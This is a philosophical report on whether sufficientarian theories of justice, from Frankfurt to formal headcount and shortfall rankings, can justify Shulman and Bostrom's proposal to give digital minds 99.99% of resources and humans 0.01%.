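# Is a small share enough? Sufficiency thresholds and the division of wealth between humans and digital minds

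## The proposed division of wealth and the idea of having enough

A digital mind is a computer system that has welfare, so that its life can go well or badly for it. Nobody knows whether any exists yet. If such minds come to exist in large numbers, they and humans will draw on one stock of resources, and somebody will have to decide who gets how much. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compared three policies for that situation:

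- (A) humans receive 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries receive 100% of resources;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%.

A super-beneficiary is a being far more efficient than any human at turning resources into its own well-being. In this report, the split is a division of wealth in which digital minds receive nearly everything and all humans together receive a very small fraction, the human share. Policy C is the standard example of the split.

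Shulman and Bostrom think C does well by two very different standards. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, would find C about 99.99% as good as B. They estimate that C may be 90% or more as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective, because an economy of digital minds would produce many orders of magnitude more wealth than exists today.

The two estimates rest on different relations between resources and value. Twice the hardware can run twice as many happy digital minds, so for the utilitarian, losing one ten-thousandth of the resources means losing about one ten-thousandth of the value. Human interests do not grow in proportion to resources. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that a very high standard of living for everyone now alive would take very little of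 the total, and that a person has few selfish uses for a billion times as much physical stuff.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic working for Arb Research complains that Shulman and Bostrom never spell out the argument for the 90% figure, which presumably relies on diminishing returns. The critic adds that Bostrom doubted in his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* whether returns would diminish so quickly, since a very advanced society might have invented new, resource-intensive ways for humans to reach very high well-being.

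The rate matters a great deal. Suppose that a person's welfare is zero at bare subsistence and grows with the logarithm of resources, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from A to C divides human resources by 10,000, which undoes four tenfold increases. That loss is a tenth of the welfare under A only if A would have given people 10^40 times subsistence, which is a very large amount even for astronomical wealth. Suppose instead that welfare approaches a ceiling, and that the shortfall from the ceiling is inversely proportional to resources. Then A needs to provide only about 100,000 times subsistence, because C would leave each person with ten times subsistence, which yields 90% of the maximum. So the 90% estimate in effect assumes that human welfare levels off much faster than a logarithm does.

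### The four reasons for the compromise

Shulman and Bostrom write that, before anyone knows how things will turn out, it seems attractive to accept a lower chance of A and a lower chance of B in exchange for a higher chance of C. They do not ask anyone to prefer C to their own favourite. They list four reasons for the trade in a single sentence (moral error, moral pluralism, game theory and realpolitik) without explaining them.

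The argument from moral error is the easiest to quantify. Suppose someone gives even odds to the utilitarian and human-centred standards, and scores each policy under each standard as a fraction of the best outcome by that standard. Policy A scores 1 on one standard and almost 0 on the other, so it averages about 0.5. Policy B has the reverse scores and the same average. Policy C averages about 0.95. This result depends on the scoring method. When discussing uncertainty about the ethics of creating new lives, Shulman and Bostrom concede that some methods of handling moral uncertainty favour spending everything on super-beneficiaries, even for a person who thinks this is probably not the best use of resources. They find it more plausible to set at least some resources aside for existing humans.

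The pluralist reason for dividing the wealth holds even if there is no doubt about who is right. People hold both kinds of value, and an outcome that satisfies only one of them shuts out everyone who holds the other. The game-theoretic reason is presumably that a party already sure of nine tenths of what it wants has little to gain from a fight it might lose. The realpolitik reason is that neither A nor B is likely to win the consent of those it leaves with nothing.

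### Why digital minds might have such strong claims

"Super-beneficiary" is a more polite term for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature in a 1974 thought experiment that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them all. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Two of them, cost of living and subjective speed, depend on few assumptions about what well-being is.

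Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of computer hardware for a digital mind to fall well below the cost of supporting a human brain and body. The gap persists beyond subsistence, because housing and transport cost more than their virtual equivalents, and because digital minds need not be affected by bad weather, pollution, disease or ageing. They give the example of an energy budget that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. These figures are hypothetical, and the critic from Arb Research notes that Shulman and Bostrom cite no source for the claim about relative costs and offer little argument for it beyond the falling price of hardware.

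Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a person, perhaps millions. Shulman and Bostrom measure the benefit of a longer life by the time a mind experiences rather than by clock time, so a digital mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year gets a thousand years' worth of benefit. The extra speed requires more spending on hardware, but the benefit grows almost in proportion to that spending at first, and the cost of further acceleration rises steeply only near the technology's limits. Humans can't buy anything comparable, so value by the utilitarian's measure keeps rising with resources long after an individual human's welfare has leveled off.

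Another of the nine routes is the ease of copying software. The Arb Research critic fairly objects that although more minds produce more total welfare, large numbers don't make any single mind more efficient, and a super-beneficiary is defined by its efficiency. The number of minds still matters to the division of wealth, because each mind has its own interests even if its efficiency is ordinary.

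All of this depends on digital minds having welfare. If the machines that receive 99.99% of the wealth cannot benefit from it, policy C wastes almost all of it. In *Beyond human minds*, a compilation of interviews from 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill thinks it very likely that AI systems more capable than humans will have moral status, and adds that anyone should be at least highly uncertain. In the same compilation, Shulman thinks it pretty likely that there will be vast numbers of AIs with desires, and that many of them could be said to have welfare.

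Specialists also tend to think digital minds are possible, but few expect super-beneficiaries soon. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90% chance that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle and a 65% chance that someone will create them by 2100. The respondents' median estimate of super-beneficiaries' share of all digital-mind welfare ten years after the first digital mind was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. This is weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than it looks, because the question covered only minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Their 2020 paper would also count a mind with human capacity and very low electricity costs as a super-beneficiary, and it concerns the long run rather than the first decade. However,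 Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who regard digital minds as likely or important, which may have raised the estimates.

### All resources, or only new wealth

Policy C does not specify which resources it divides. It could cover everything, including the houses, land and savings that humans own today, or only the wealth that the new economy creates, with humans keeping what they already have. Humans cannot end up poorer in total than they are now under the narrower version, but under the broader version they could end up much poorer unless the economy grows enormously.

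If total wealth grows to G times its present level, humans will have G/10,000 times their present wealth under the broader version and 1 + (G − 1)/10,000 times under the narrower version.

| Total wealth, as a multiple of today's | Human wealth if C divides everything | Human wealth if C divides only new wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 times today's | about 1.01 times today's |
| 10,000 | the same as today's | about 2 times today's |
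| 1,000,000 | 100 times today's | about 101 times today's |

The distinction hardly matters if growth is millionfold, but if growth is hundredfold, it determines whether humans end up slightly better off or lose 99% of what they own.

Shulman and Bostrom do not explicitly choose between the versions. They describe their arrangement as preserving human property rights, which suits the narrower version better, but the percentages in C apply to resources as a whole. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines pensions, or an endowment of wealth that goes to the existing human population and that no later government can tax away. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, that the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the Solar System, are in outer space, where current territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework.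 If most future wealth belongs to nobody yet, dividing it need not dispossess anyone.

That makes a moral difference as well as a practical one. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do, often forbid redistributing other people's possessions, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. A rule that covers only new wealth can largely avoid that objection, but not entirely, because the line between old and new wealth is blurry. People who own the chip factories at the start will say that whatever the factories earn is theirs too. Even leaving Earth untouched would mean forgoing many AI minds, since, as Shulman observes, the land, water and energy that keep a human alive could sustain a far larger number of them.

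### The doctrine of sufficiency

Someone told that humans would keep one ten-thousandth of the total and live splendidly on it may well reply that the fraction doesn't matter if they have enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic statement of this view, called the doctrine of sufficiency, in the 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. The doctrine holds that what matters morally about money is that each person should have enough. If everyone did, Frankfurt wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". Frankfurt's later book *On Inequality* says more mildly that the difference would be of no "special or deliberate concern", which leaves more room for worries about what inequality leads to, such as a loss of political power.

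The views that grew out of this doctrine are called sufficientarianism. Sufficientarians agree that what matters most in distribution is that each individual has enough. They disagree about the threshold, the level that counts as enough, and about the currency, what that level is measured in. Frankfurt measured it in money and held that a person has enough when they are, or reasonably should be, content with having no more than they do. Others measure welfare, or capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be.

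Philosophers usually sort these views by three theses. Paula Casal drew the distinction between a positive and a negative thesis in 2007, and Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, added the third:

- The positive thesis is the claim that it is especially important for individuals to reach the threshold.
- The negative thesis is the claim that once everyone has enough, no further distributive principle applies.
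- The shift thesis is the claim that reasons to benefit someone change in kind or strength at the threshold but do not vanish above it.

Frankfurt's sentence about "no moral consequence" expresses the negative thesis, which has attracted most of the criticism. Shields offered the shift thesis as the truth that the critics had overlooked. It holds that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and reasons of a different sort to give them more. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, goes further and argues that the standard theses leave the view needlessly open to objections. Timmer's replacement has three parts. There are reasons that are not merely instrumental to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others; at least two of those ranges lie on the same scale; and the lower a range lies, the more priority it has. This definition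 leaves open how to distribute benefits above the threshold, so a sufficientarian of Timmer's kind may add an egalitarian or utilitarian rule for that range.

A sufficientarian asks first whether anyone falls below a particular level. A strict egalitarian instead judges a change in distribution by whether it makes people more equal, and a prioritarian holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Both of these rival views apply in the same way however well off people are.

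Whether policy C gives humans more or less than an equal share depends on the number of digital minds. If each human and each digital mind received the same amount, humans together would get exactly 0.01% when there were 9,999 digital minds for every human. C gives humans less than an equal share if there are fewer digital minds than that, and more if there are more. In the interview, Shulman imagines 10 billion humans alongside a trillion AIs, or a billion trillion. An equal division would give humans about 1% of the total in the smaller case and about one hundred-billionth in the larger, where C would give them ten million times their equal share. Shulman and Bostrom worry that, as digital minds multiply, a universal basic income that paid everyone equally would fall below what a human needs to stay alive, and that one aimed at equal benefits would fund a year of life for a digital mind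 rather than one more day for a human.

But unequal incomes can also be fair. The Arb Research critic replies that many countries pay disability benefits to some citizens and not to others, and that few people call this unfair discrimination. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more. Sufficientarianism allows for this because it requires that everyone have enough, and having enough may cost much more for a human, who has biological needs such as food, than for a digital mind.

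### From compromise to sufficiency

The doctrine of sufficiency thus seems well suited to policy C, but Shulman and Bostrom never invoke it. One of the minimum levels they floated for humans in 2023, a fantastically good life for everybody, does sound sufficientarian. But they present C as a compromise between moral views that would otherwise favour A or B, and say that privileges for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory". The closest they come to a principle is an analogy with minorities that are expensive to support but that most people think it acceptable to protect. Their examples are the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family, and only the first two have much to do with whether anyone has enough.

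A deeper foundation is worth looking for because compromises can lapse. Two of the four reasons for C appeal to bargaining and politics, and their force depends on humans having something to bargain with. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a good shared future than to find an arrangement under which neither side later tramples the other. Shulman points out in the interview that AIs running a million times faster than humans would experience a million years in one calendar year, which is a long time for any promise to last. He and Bostrom also ask whether measures that look like a fair bargain in advance would still be permissible when the time comes to carry them out. A claim of justice to have enough would help, since it does not weaken when the claimant loses power.

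However, C fits sufficientarianism less closely than it first appears. A threshold is an absolute level and 0.01% is a proportion, so no sufficientarian can approve of the figure without knowing the size of the total and how many people share it. C also doesn't specify how humans should divide their portion. One family could own the entire human share while everyone else starved, and the percentages would still match those Shulman and Bostrom specify. A sufficientarian would object to this because they care about each individual.

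Digital minds are also individuals with welfare, so a consistent sufficientarian has to ask whether they have enough. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds copy themselves freely, claims to transfer payments become effectively insatiable. There might then never be a surplus, meaning wealth left over once every individual has reached the threshold.

Suppose it does appear. The compromise includes a reason to give the surplus to super-beneficiaries, which is that total utilitarians value what super-beneficiaries would do with it. The positive thesis provides no such reason. The negative thesis rules out complaints about how the surplus is distributed, but it would equally rule them out if a single human trillionaire received all of it. A shift thesis, or a utilitarian rule of the kind that Timmer's definition permits above the threshold, might support giving the surplus to super-beneficiaries,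 but then much of the justification would come from that further principle.

Whether sufficiency can justify the split therefore depends on four questions. Does sufficientarianism, stated exactly, support the split, or is it merely compatible with it? Where does the threshold lie for a human being? Does that threshold stay fixed as total wealth grows, or does it rise as more becomes possible, so that a share that is ample by today's standards would one day be too little? Who, if anyone, has a claim to the surplus?

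## What formal rankings by sufficiency imply for the division

How large the human share must be is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let N be the number of humans, c the yearly cost of keeping one human at the threshold, and W the economy's total yearly output. Keeping every human at the threshold costs Nc, so the human share is large enough only if it is at least

Nc/W.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or about $14,500 for each of about 8.3 billion people. If policy C divides all output and people receive 0.01% of it, they would still average only $14,500 a year after 10,000-fold growth. Giving everyone $1 million a year would cost $8.3 quadrillion, and a 0.01% share would cover that only once output is roughly 700,000 times today's.

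| Yearly cost of enough, per person | Growth at which 0.01% covers it | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about 700-fold | 222 | 25 |
| $14,500 | 10,000-fold | 312 | 35 |
| $100,000 | about 70,000-fold | 377 | 43 |
| $1 million | about 700,000-fold | 455 | 51 |

Because growth compounds, a threshold a thousand times higher only about doubles the wait. But the table holds the population and c fixed. The required share shrinks as output grows only if Nc grows more slowly than W.

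Meeting the Nc/W condition also doesn't guarantee that any particular person has enough. Suppose output has grown 700,000-fold, so that the human share could provide everyone with $1 million a year. If the richest 1% of humans take 99.5% of it, everyone else lives on about $5,000. More generally, if the poorest human gets a fraction f of the human average, the share has to be at least Nc/(fW). If f is a tenth, C needs growth of about 7 million-fold rather than 700,000-fold. Needs also differ between people, and someone who requires round-the-clock care costs more than c, so a more careful condition would add up each person's own cost instead of multiplying c by N.

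### When there isn't enough for everyone

For much of the growth in that table, the human share would leave some people short, and a sufficientarian needs a way to compare bad outcomes. There are three main candidates:

- The headcount ranks outcomes by how many individuals reach the threshold.
- The total shortfall adds up how far below it everyone else is.
- The weighted shortfall does the same but counts a given gap for more when it belongs to someone worse off.

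Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units are divided equally, everyone gets four and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Frankfurt concluded that under scarcity a society should maximise the headcount, the number of people who have enough.

The total shortfall is the same under both divisions, since ten people need fifty units and there are forty, leaving ten units missing either way. The weighted shortfall differs, but it gives the wrong ranking. If each gap is squared before adding, equal division scores 10 (ten gaps of one unit) and Frankfurt's division scores 50 (two gaps of five), so the outcome in which everyone dies ranks higher. The problem comes from measuring gaps in units of the resource, because four units are no better than none if both mean death. If gaps are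 measured in years of life, equal division leaves ten people with the largest possible gap and Frankfurt's division leaves two, so all three rankings place saving the eight higher.

So the headcount is most convincing when welfare drops sharply below the threshold. At a comfortable income there is no such drop, and the headcount starts to look perverse. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives an example in which welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is one half. One person has 5/8 and another has 0. Moving a quarter from the first to the second leaves them with 3/8 and 1/4, so total welfare is the same and the gap between them is much smaller. The headcount ranks this as a change for the worse, because nobody now has enough. It ranks the reverse move as an improvement, although that move takes everything from the poorer of two deprived people to lift the other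 over the threshold. Shields notes that the philosopher Dale Dorsey called such cases upward transfers.

Most contemporary sufficientarians escape this objection. *Enough is too much* (Knight 2021) explains that they hold that people who can't have enough should get as close to it as possible, which amounts to minimising some kind of shortfall. This is a sensible revision, but it means that most of Frankfurt's successors no longer defend the rule Frankfurt stated.

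### What each ranking assumes

Several economists have worked out exactly which principles commit someone to which ranking. This is useful because a person who accepts the principles has to accept the ranking, and a person who finds the ranking intolerable can find out which principle to give up. Alcantud and colleagues show that a complete and consistent ranking is the headcount if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

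- Monotonicity. If some people gain and nobody loses, the outcome is at least as good as before.
- Separability. When someone's welfare is the same in two outcomes, its level makes no difference to which outcome is better.
- Prioritarian threshold. There is some level such that having everyone at that level is better than having one person below it and all the others equally well off, however well off they are.
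- Absolute individual improvement. Suppose that one outcome is better than another. Raise one person to the maximum in the better outcome, and change that person's welfare in any way at all in the other. The better outcome must not become the worse one.

The case for the headcount depends heavily on the axiom of absolute individual improvement, which is a strange principle. Suppose that Ann has 0.9 and Ben 0.3 in one outcome, while Ann has 0.2 and Ben 0.6 in another. A utilitarian prefers the first, because Ann gains more from it than Ben loses. If Ann instead has 1 in the first and 0.99 in the second, she gains only 0.01 from the first while Ben still loses 0.3, so the utilitarian switches to the second. The axiom rules out this change of preference. Alcantud and colleagues don't recommend their axioms, and say that anyone who finds one of them unacceptable has grounds for rejecting the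 headcount.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount without assuming a threshold. Under their main axiom, if everyone starts out consuming the same things and a change in Alice's consumption makes society worse off, no change in Bob's can make up any part of the loss. They also assume separability and symmetry. Symmetry means that it makes no difference who gets which bundle of goods.

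These conditions allow at most two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three: good, middling and bad. Start with everyone on middling bundles and move Alice to a bad one, which makes society worse. Moving Bob from middling to good should then be an improvement, since under separability the value of his gain doesn't depend on Alice's position. But the main axiom rules this out. So the only possible grades are enough and not enough, and the ranking depends only on how many people have enough.

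This theorem probably doesn't carry over to a world with digital minds. Symmetry depends on a given bundle doing as much for one recipient as for another. A digital mind might need only electricity and some chips, which would be useless to a hungry human. Chambers and Ye allow the bundles to be levels of welfare, which would fix the problem but would require comparing the welfare of humans with that of digital minds. Working with observable goods had the advantage of avoiding such comparisons.

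Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, start from a yes-or-no verdict on whether each individual has enough. They impose three conditions: more capability never turns a yes into a no, one person's verdict doesn't depend on what others have, and the standard is the same for everyone. Verdicts that meet these conditions always correspond to a list of minimum combinations of capabilities, and someone has enough if they match or exceed at least one combination. The list could include a combination that suits minds without bodies. But since everyone faces the same list, a human with no food who met the digital minimum would also count as having enough. A single standard for such different beings would have to describe capabilities very abstractly.

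Basili and colleagues also characterise two shortfall rankings, one that minimises the average gap and one that gives priority to reducing the largest gap. They then consider who decides where the threshold lies, a question most of the literature neglects. They prove that a suitable vote, such as simple majority with an odd number of voters, can settle it without rewarding anyone for misreporting their opinion, provided that opinions have a certain regular structure. The difficulty in dividing wealth between humans and digital minds is deciding who votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would give digital minds control of transfer payments and property rights once they formed a huge majority. The same principles would let digital minds decide how much is enough for a human.

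The most developed shortfall ranking comes from Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*. It gives lexical priority to people below the threshold, which means that any gain for them as a group outweighs every gain above it. The comparison has two steps:

1. Add up g(u) − D for everyone below the threshold, where u is a person's lifetime welfare. The function g makes a given gain count for more the worse off someone is. The constant D is at least as high as any value that g takes below the threshold, so each person there makes the sum smaller. The outcome with the higher sum is better.
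2. If the sums are equal, add up g(u) − g(α) for everyone at or above the threshold, where α is a fixed level of welfare called the critical level. Again the higher sum wins.

The constant D determines how much the ranking resembles a headcount. At its lowest permitted value, only the size of the gaps matters. Any higher value adds a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, and as D grows without limit the ranking approaches Frankfurt's. A fixed penalty of any size brings back a mild form of the problem with upward transfers. If someone exactly at the threshold gives a little to a person far below it, the result ranks as worse, because the donor falls below the threshold and adds another penalty.

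### Humans and digital minds competing for the same budget

To see how these rankings would apply to a mixed population, suppose there are 10 humans and 1,000 digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy budget supports 120 years of digital life for each year of human life, so let a human need 120 units of resources a year and a digital mind 1. Together they need 2,200 units, but only 1,800 are available. Suppose also that each individual's welfare, up to the threshold, is the fraction of their need that they receive.

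| Ranking | Digital minds | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | all have enough | six have enough, and four don't |
| Total shortfall | all have enough | together they lack 400 of the 1,200 units they need, in any pattern |
| Squared shortfall | each gets 99.7% of its need | each gets about 67% of their need |
| Worst off first | each gets 82% of its need | each gets 82% of their need |

Ranking by headcount favors the minds that need the least, because the resources one human needs can bring 120 digital minds to their threshold. Ranking by total shortfall also favors digital minds, since a unit of resources closes a digital mind's whole gap but less than a hundredth of a human's. Squaring the gaps helps humans a little, mainly by spreading the deprivation equally among them. Only the rule that gives priority to the worst off provides humans with the same fraction of their needs as digital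 minds.

That protection disappears if the digital minds copy themselves. Once there are 1,800 of them, the entire budget goes to digital minds under the headcount. The same happens under the squared shortfall at about 1,815. The rule that puts the worst off first protects humans at larger numbers, but with a million digital minds everyone gets about 0.2% of what they need, which is fatal for a human. Shulman and Bostrom's worry about the basic income therefore arises under every ranking in the table if new minds acquire claims as soon as they exist and nothing limits their number.

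If M is the number of digital minds and d is the cost of keeping one at its threshold, then everyone can have enough only if

Nc + Md ≤ W.

Growth in W can support more minds, but if copying is cheap and profitable, M may rise until the added wealth can support no more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting M instead. They write that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, human societies would surely regulate reproduction. Anyone who wanted to create a child might have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. The bond fits sufficientarianism well because the creator pays d in advance, so new minds don't drain the resources that keep others at the threshold.

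A bond that covers running costs might still be too small. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete digital minds very often and replace them with newer versions. This could produce enormous numbers of mature minds that exist only briefly, though they could have lived for a long time. In the ranking from Bossert and colleagues, u is the welfare of a whole life. If having enough includes living for a reasonable length of time, each mind deleted this early has a life below the threshold, and later growth cannot change that. The value of d would then have to include the cost of keeping a mind running long after it had stopped earning enough to support itself.

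### Whether creating another mind is an improvement

So far the rankings have compared ways of treating minds that already exist, but the division of wealth also involves a decision about how many to create. In a fixed population, maximising the number of individuals who have enough is the same as minimising the number who don't. When the population can vary, these goals are no longer equivalent. Maximising the number who have enough gives a reason to create contented digital minds without limit, and even to leave existing humans short if the same resources would create a larger number of such minds. If the goal is instead to minimise the number who don't have enough, there is no reason to create anyone, and some reason not to if a new mind might end up without enough.

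Critical-level versions of sufficientarianism replace this ambiguity with a rule. The critical level α is the lifetime welfare at which adding someone, without affecting anyone else, makes the world neither better nor worse. Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, studied the case in which α equals the sufficiency threshold. The more general theory from Bossert and colleagues allows α to be above the threshold. They prove that α can't be below the threshold if the ranking gives lexical priority to people below the threshold and satisfies the strong Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one.

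Suppose the threshold is 10 and the critical level is 6. Adding a person with a welfare of 8 would then improve a population in which everyone is below the threshold. Under lexical priority, this improvement outweighs anything that happens above the threshold. So it would be better to have this person at 8 than at 12, because at 8 they improve the group below the threshold. But that is absurd, since the person is better off at 12 and nobody else is affected.

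Under this ranking, creating a digital mind that will fall below the threshold always makes things worse, and no number of flourishing minds can make up for it. Creating one above the critical level is good, but only as a tie-breaker between outcomes that are equally good for those below the threshold. If the critical level is higher than the threshold, creating a mind between the two counts slightly against an outcome, even though that mind has enough. A society that followed this ranking would build digital minds only if it was very sure they would do well.

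If the threshold is high, adding one mind in torment can rank above adding many minds with pleasant lives. Suppose the threshold is a welfare of 10, where zero is a life just worth living, and shortfalls are unweighted. Adding a million digital minds with a pleasant but insufficient welfare of 9 creates a total shortfall of 1,000,000. Adding one mind in torment, at −1,000, creates a shortfall of 1,010 and therefore ranks higher. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and weighting the shortfalls only changes the numbers needed to produce it.

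Bossert and colleagues show that their rankings avoid it only when the threshold is zero, or when the threshold is below zero and the critical level is zero. The repugnant conclusion is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. To avoid that as well, the threshold has to be exactly zero and the critical level has to be above zero. But a threshold of zero corresponds to a life that is just worth living, and policy C is appealing because humans would live splendidly. The theory would need some other basis for giving humans such good lives, perhaps a second and higher threshold, which Bossert and colleagues leave for future work.

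### How much priority the threshold deserves

Under lexical priority, no amount of bliss among digital minds could justify leaving one human below the threshold. This seems attractive as protection for humans, but Knight argues that it is more than justice demands. If the threshold is 100, lexical priority favours giving two people (100, 100) over (200, 99), even though one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain 1. It would also favour bringing all eleven people to 100 if ten had 200 and one had 99, and Knight notes that the ten could be billions.

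In the division between humans and digital minds, the billions could be digital minds and the one at 99 a human. The billions could equally be all of humanity, asked to give up everything above the threshold to raise one digital mind by a single unit. In a population of trillions, there would nearly always be someone below the threshold who could benefit from a little more help, so lexical priority might never allow anyone to keep a surplus.

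Roger Crisp, who defends lexical priority, restricts it to benefits that aren't trivial. Knight replies that a minute increase in a benefit, just enough to make it non-trivial, can hardly change its weight from almost nothing to more than everything above the threshold. Crisp and others also object to the alternative, because letting many small benefits add up could justify leaving someone in agony. Knight answers with the example of replacing a shabby airport terminal, which will give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings but will probably cause a handful of serious injuries among the builders. Most people would go ahead. The example is fairly persuasive when nobody can know in advance who will be harmed, but less so for a policy that knowingly leaves identifiable people short.

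Knight also objects on grounds of responsibility. Suppose 100 is enough and there are two possible outcomes. In the first, hard-working people have 200 and people who burned down their own houses have 99. In the second, the hard-working people have 100 and those who burned down their houses have 200. Lexical priority prefers the second because everyone has enough. A similar complaint would apply to someone who creates a thousand digital copies and cannot support them. However, the copies didn't choose to exist, so the complaint justifies making the creator pay rather than leaving the copies in need.

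Knight's alternative is weighted sufficientarianism, which gives benefits below the threshold extra but finite weight. Knight admits that this doesn't automatically solve the problem. If each unit above the threshold counts for 1 and each unit below it counts for 101, the outcome (200, 99) scores 20,199 and (100, 100) scores 20,200. The weighted view then ranks (100, 100) higher, as lexical priority does. In this case, the ranking reverses only if the weight is below 100.

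Suppose that a unit of resources produces e times as much welfare in a super-beneficiary above the threshold as in a human below it. The weighted view gives the unit to the human only if the extra weight on welfare below the threshold is greater than e. With Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy figures, e is about 120, so Knight's illustrative weight of 101 would still give the unit to the digital mind, even though that weight is already excessive for trade-offs between two people. If digital minds were a million times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, the weight would have to exceed a million, and almost nobody would accept that weight for trade-offs among humans.

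A weight that rises steeply as someone falls further below the threshold would do better, since it could protect people from starvation without insisting on the last unit of comfort. But humans would then have a secure claim only to something less than the threshold. Knight points out that a weighted sufficientarian would also have to justify the exact weight as well as the threshold. Lexical priority avoids having to justify a weight. It also reliably guarantees humans enough, but it makes extreme demands on everyone else, while the more moderate weighted version guarantees humans less as digital minds become more efficient.

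### When everyone has enough

Now suppose that W is large enough to bring every human and every digital mind to its threshold, and that the wealth within each group reaches all of its members. Under policy C, the number of individuals below the threshold is then zero, and so are the total and weighted shortfalls. No other policy can rank above C if the ranking counts only shortfalls.

The sufficiency view also ranks A no worse than C, on a charitable reading of A. If digital minds exist and get nothing, A leaves them all below their threshold and ranks below C. But humans could own everything and pay for the digital minds' upkeep, or never create any. In both cases the shortfall is zero, as it is in C. Alcantud and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the headcount in a fixed population, where all distributions that give everyone enough are equally good. So the view permits C, but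 it also permits humans to keep the entire surplus. It rules out B as long as there are humans alive to go without.

A sufficientarian can break the tie by adding a rule for welfare above the threshold, such as the second step in the ranking from Bossert and colleagues. With a fixed population and enough for all, their theory maximises the sum of g(u) subject to a minimum for each individual. This has the same form as policy C, a floor for humans with the rest going where it does the most good. If g is a straight line above the threshold and super-beneficiaries always gain more from an extra unit, humans get exactly the threshold, so their share is Nc/W. With a threshold of $1 million a year, that share is 0.01% when output is 700,000 times today's, and about 0.000007% when it is a billion times today's. A fixed percentage would then give humans far too much. Humans could get more if g flattened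 at high levels of welfare, but their share would depend on how quickly it flattened.

Breaking the tie has a drawback for anyone who favors sufficiency because it leaves people alone once they have enough. Alcantud and colleagues show that the headcount satisfies a liberal principle of noninterference. Suppose society prefers one outcome to another, and then one person's welfare rises in both or falls in both, and nobody else's changes. If that person is still better off in the outcome society preferred, society must not switch to the other. They cite an earlier proof by Mariotti and Veneziani that no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy noninterference, rank outcomes higher when everyone is better off, and avoid making one person a dictator. Adding up welfare above the threshold meets the last two conditions, so a sufficientarian who uses the sum to choose C over A has to give up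 noninterference.

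## Philosophical accounts of where the threshold lies

The size of the share humans need depends on c, the yearly cost of keeping one human at the threshold. That cost could be $1,000 or $1 million, depending on what people must have before justice entitles them to nothing more. Sufficientarians disagree widely about this. Some set the threshold by a person's own attitude to their life, others by what any human being needs.

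### Contentment

Frankfurt holds that a person has enough money when they are reasonably content with what they have. Such a person may still welcome a pay rise, but doesn't think their satisfaction with life depends on it. They may also be unhappy for other reasons. Someone made miserable by a divorce has enough money if no additional sum would relieve the misery.

Frankfurt chose this standard because he thinks people who compare their income with other people's lose sight of what they themselves care about and how much money that takes. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, describes it as a non-comparative standard that may differ from person to person. A monk and a yachtsman would have very different thresholds, and c would be an average of the two.

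The main difficulty with basing the threshold on contentment is that people adapt to what they have. Someone who has always been poor may be content with very little, while a billionaire may feel deprived. Frankfurt can answer that neither attitude is reasonable. That is a fair answer, but it makes the threshold depend on what it is reasonable to be content with, and Frankfurt offers no measure of that.

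The technology that policy C assumes makes the problem worse. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will be able to control human motivation directly and in fairly fine detail, and that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. The easiest way to make humans content with 0.01% might then be to alter them. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist, because a designer could have engineered the gladness. Humans' contentment with a small share would deserve the same suspicion if it had been engineered.

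### Where compassion ends

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp measures sufficiency in welfare and finds the threshold by imagining an impartial and compassionate spectator. This spectator gives extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, whereas the benevolent spectator utilitarians often imagine counts equal gains equally no matter who receives them. But Crisp's spectator feels no compassion for the rich merely because others are richer. The threshold is the level of welfare at which the spectator stops feeling compassion.

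Crisp considers setting the threshold at the point where people have everything they need, but rejects this as too low. A society of wealthy, flourishing people might also contain a very poor group whose members lack nothing they need. Crisp thinks compassion would still support giving that group some of the others' money, even if they would spend it on things that nobody could call needs.

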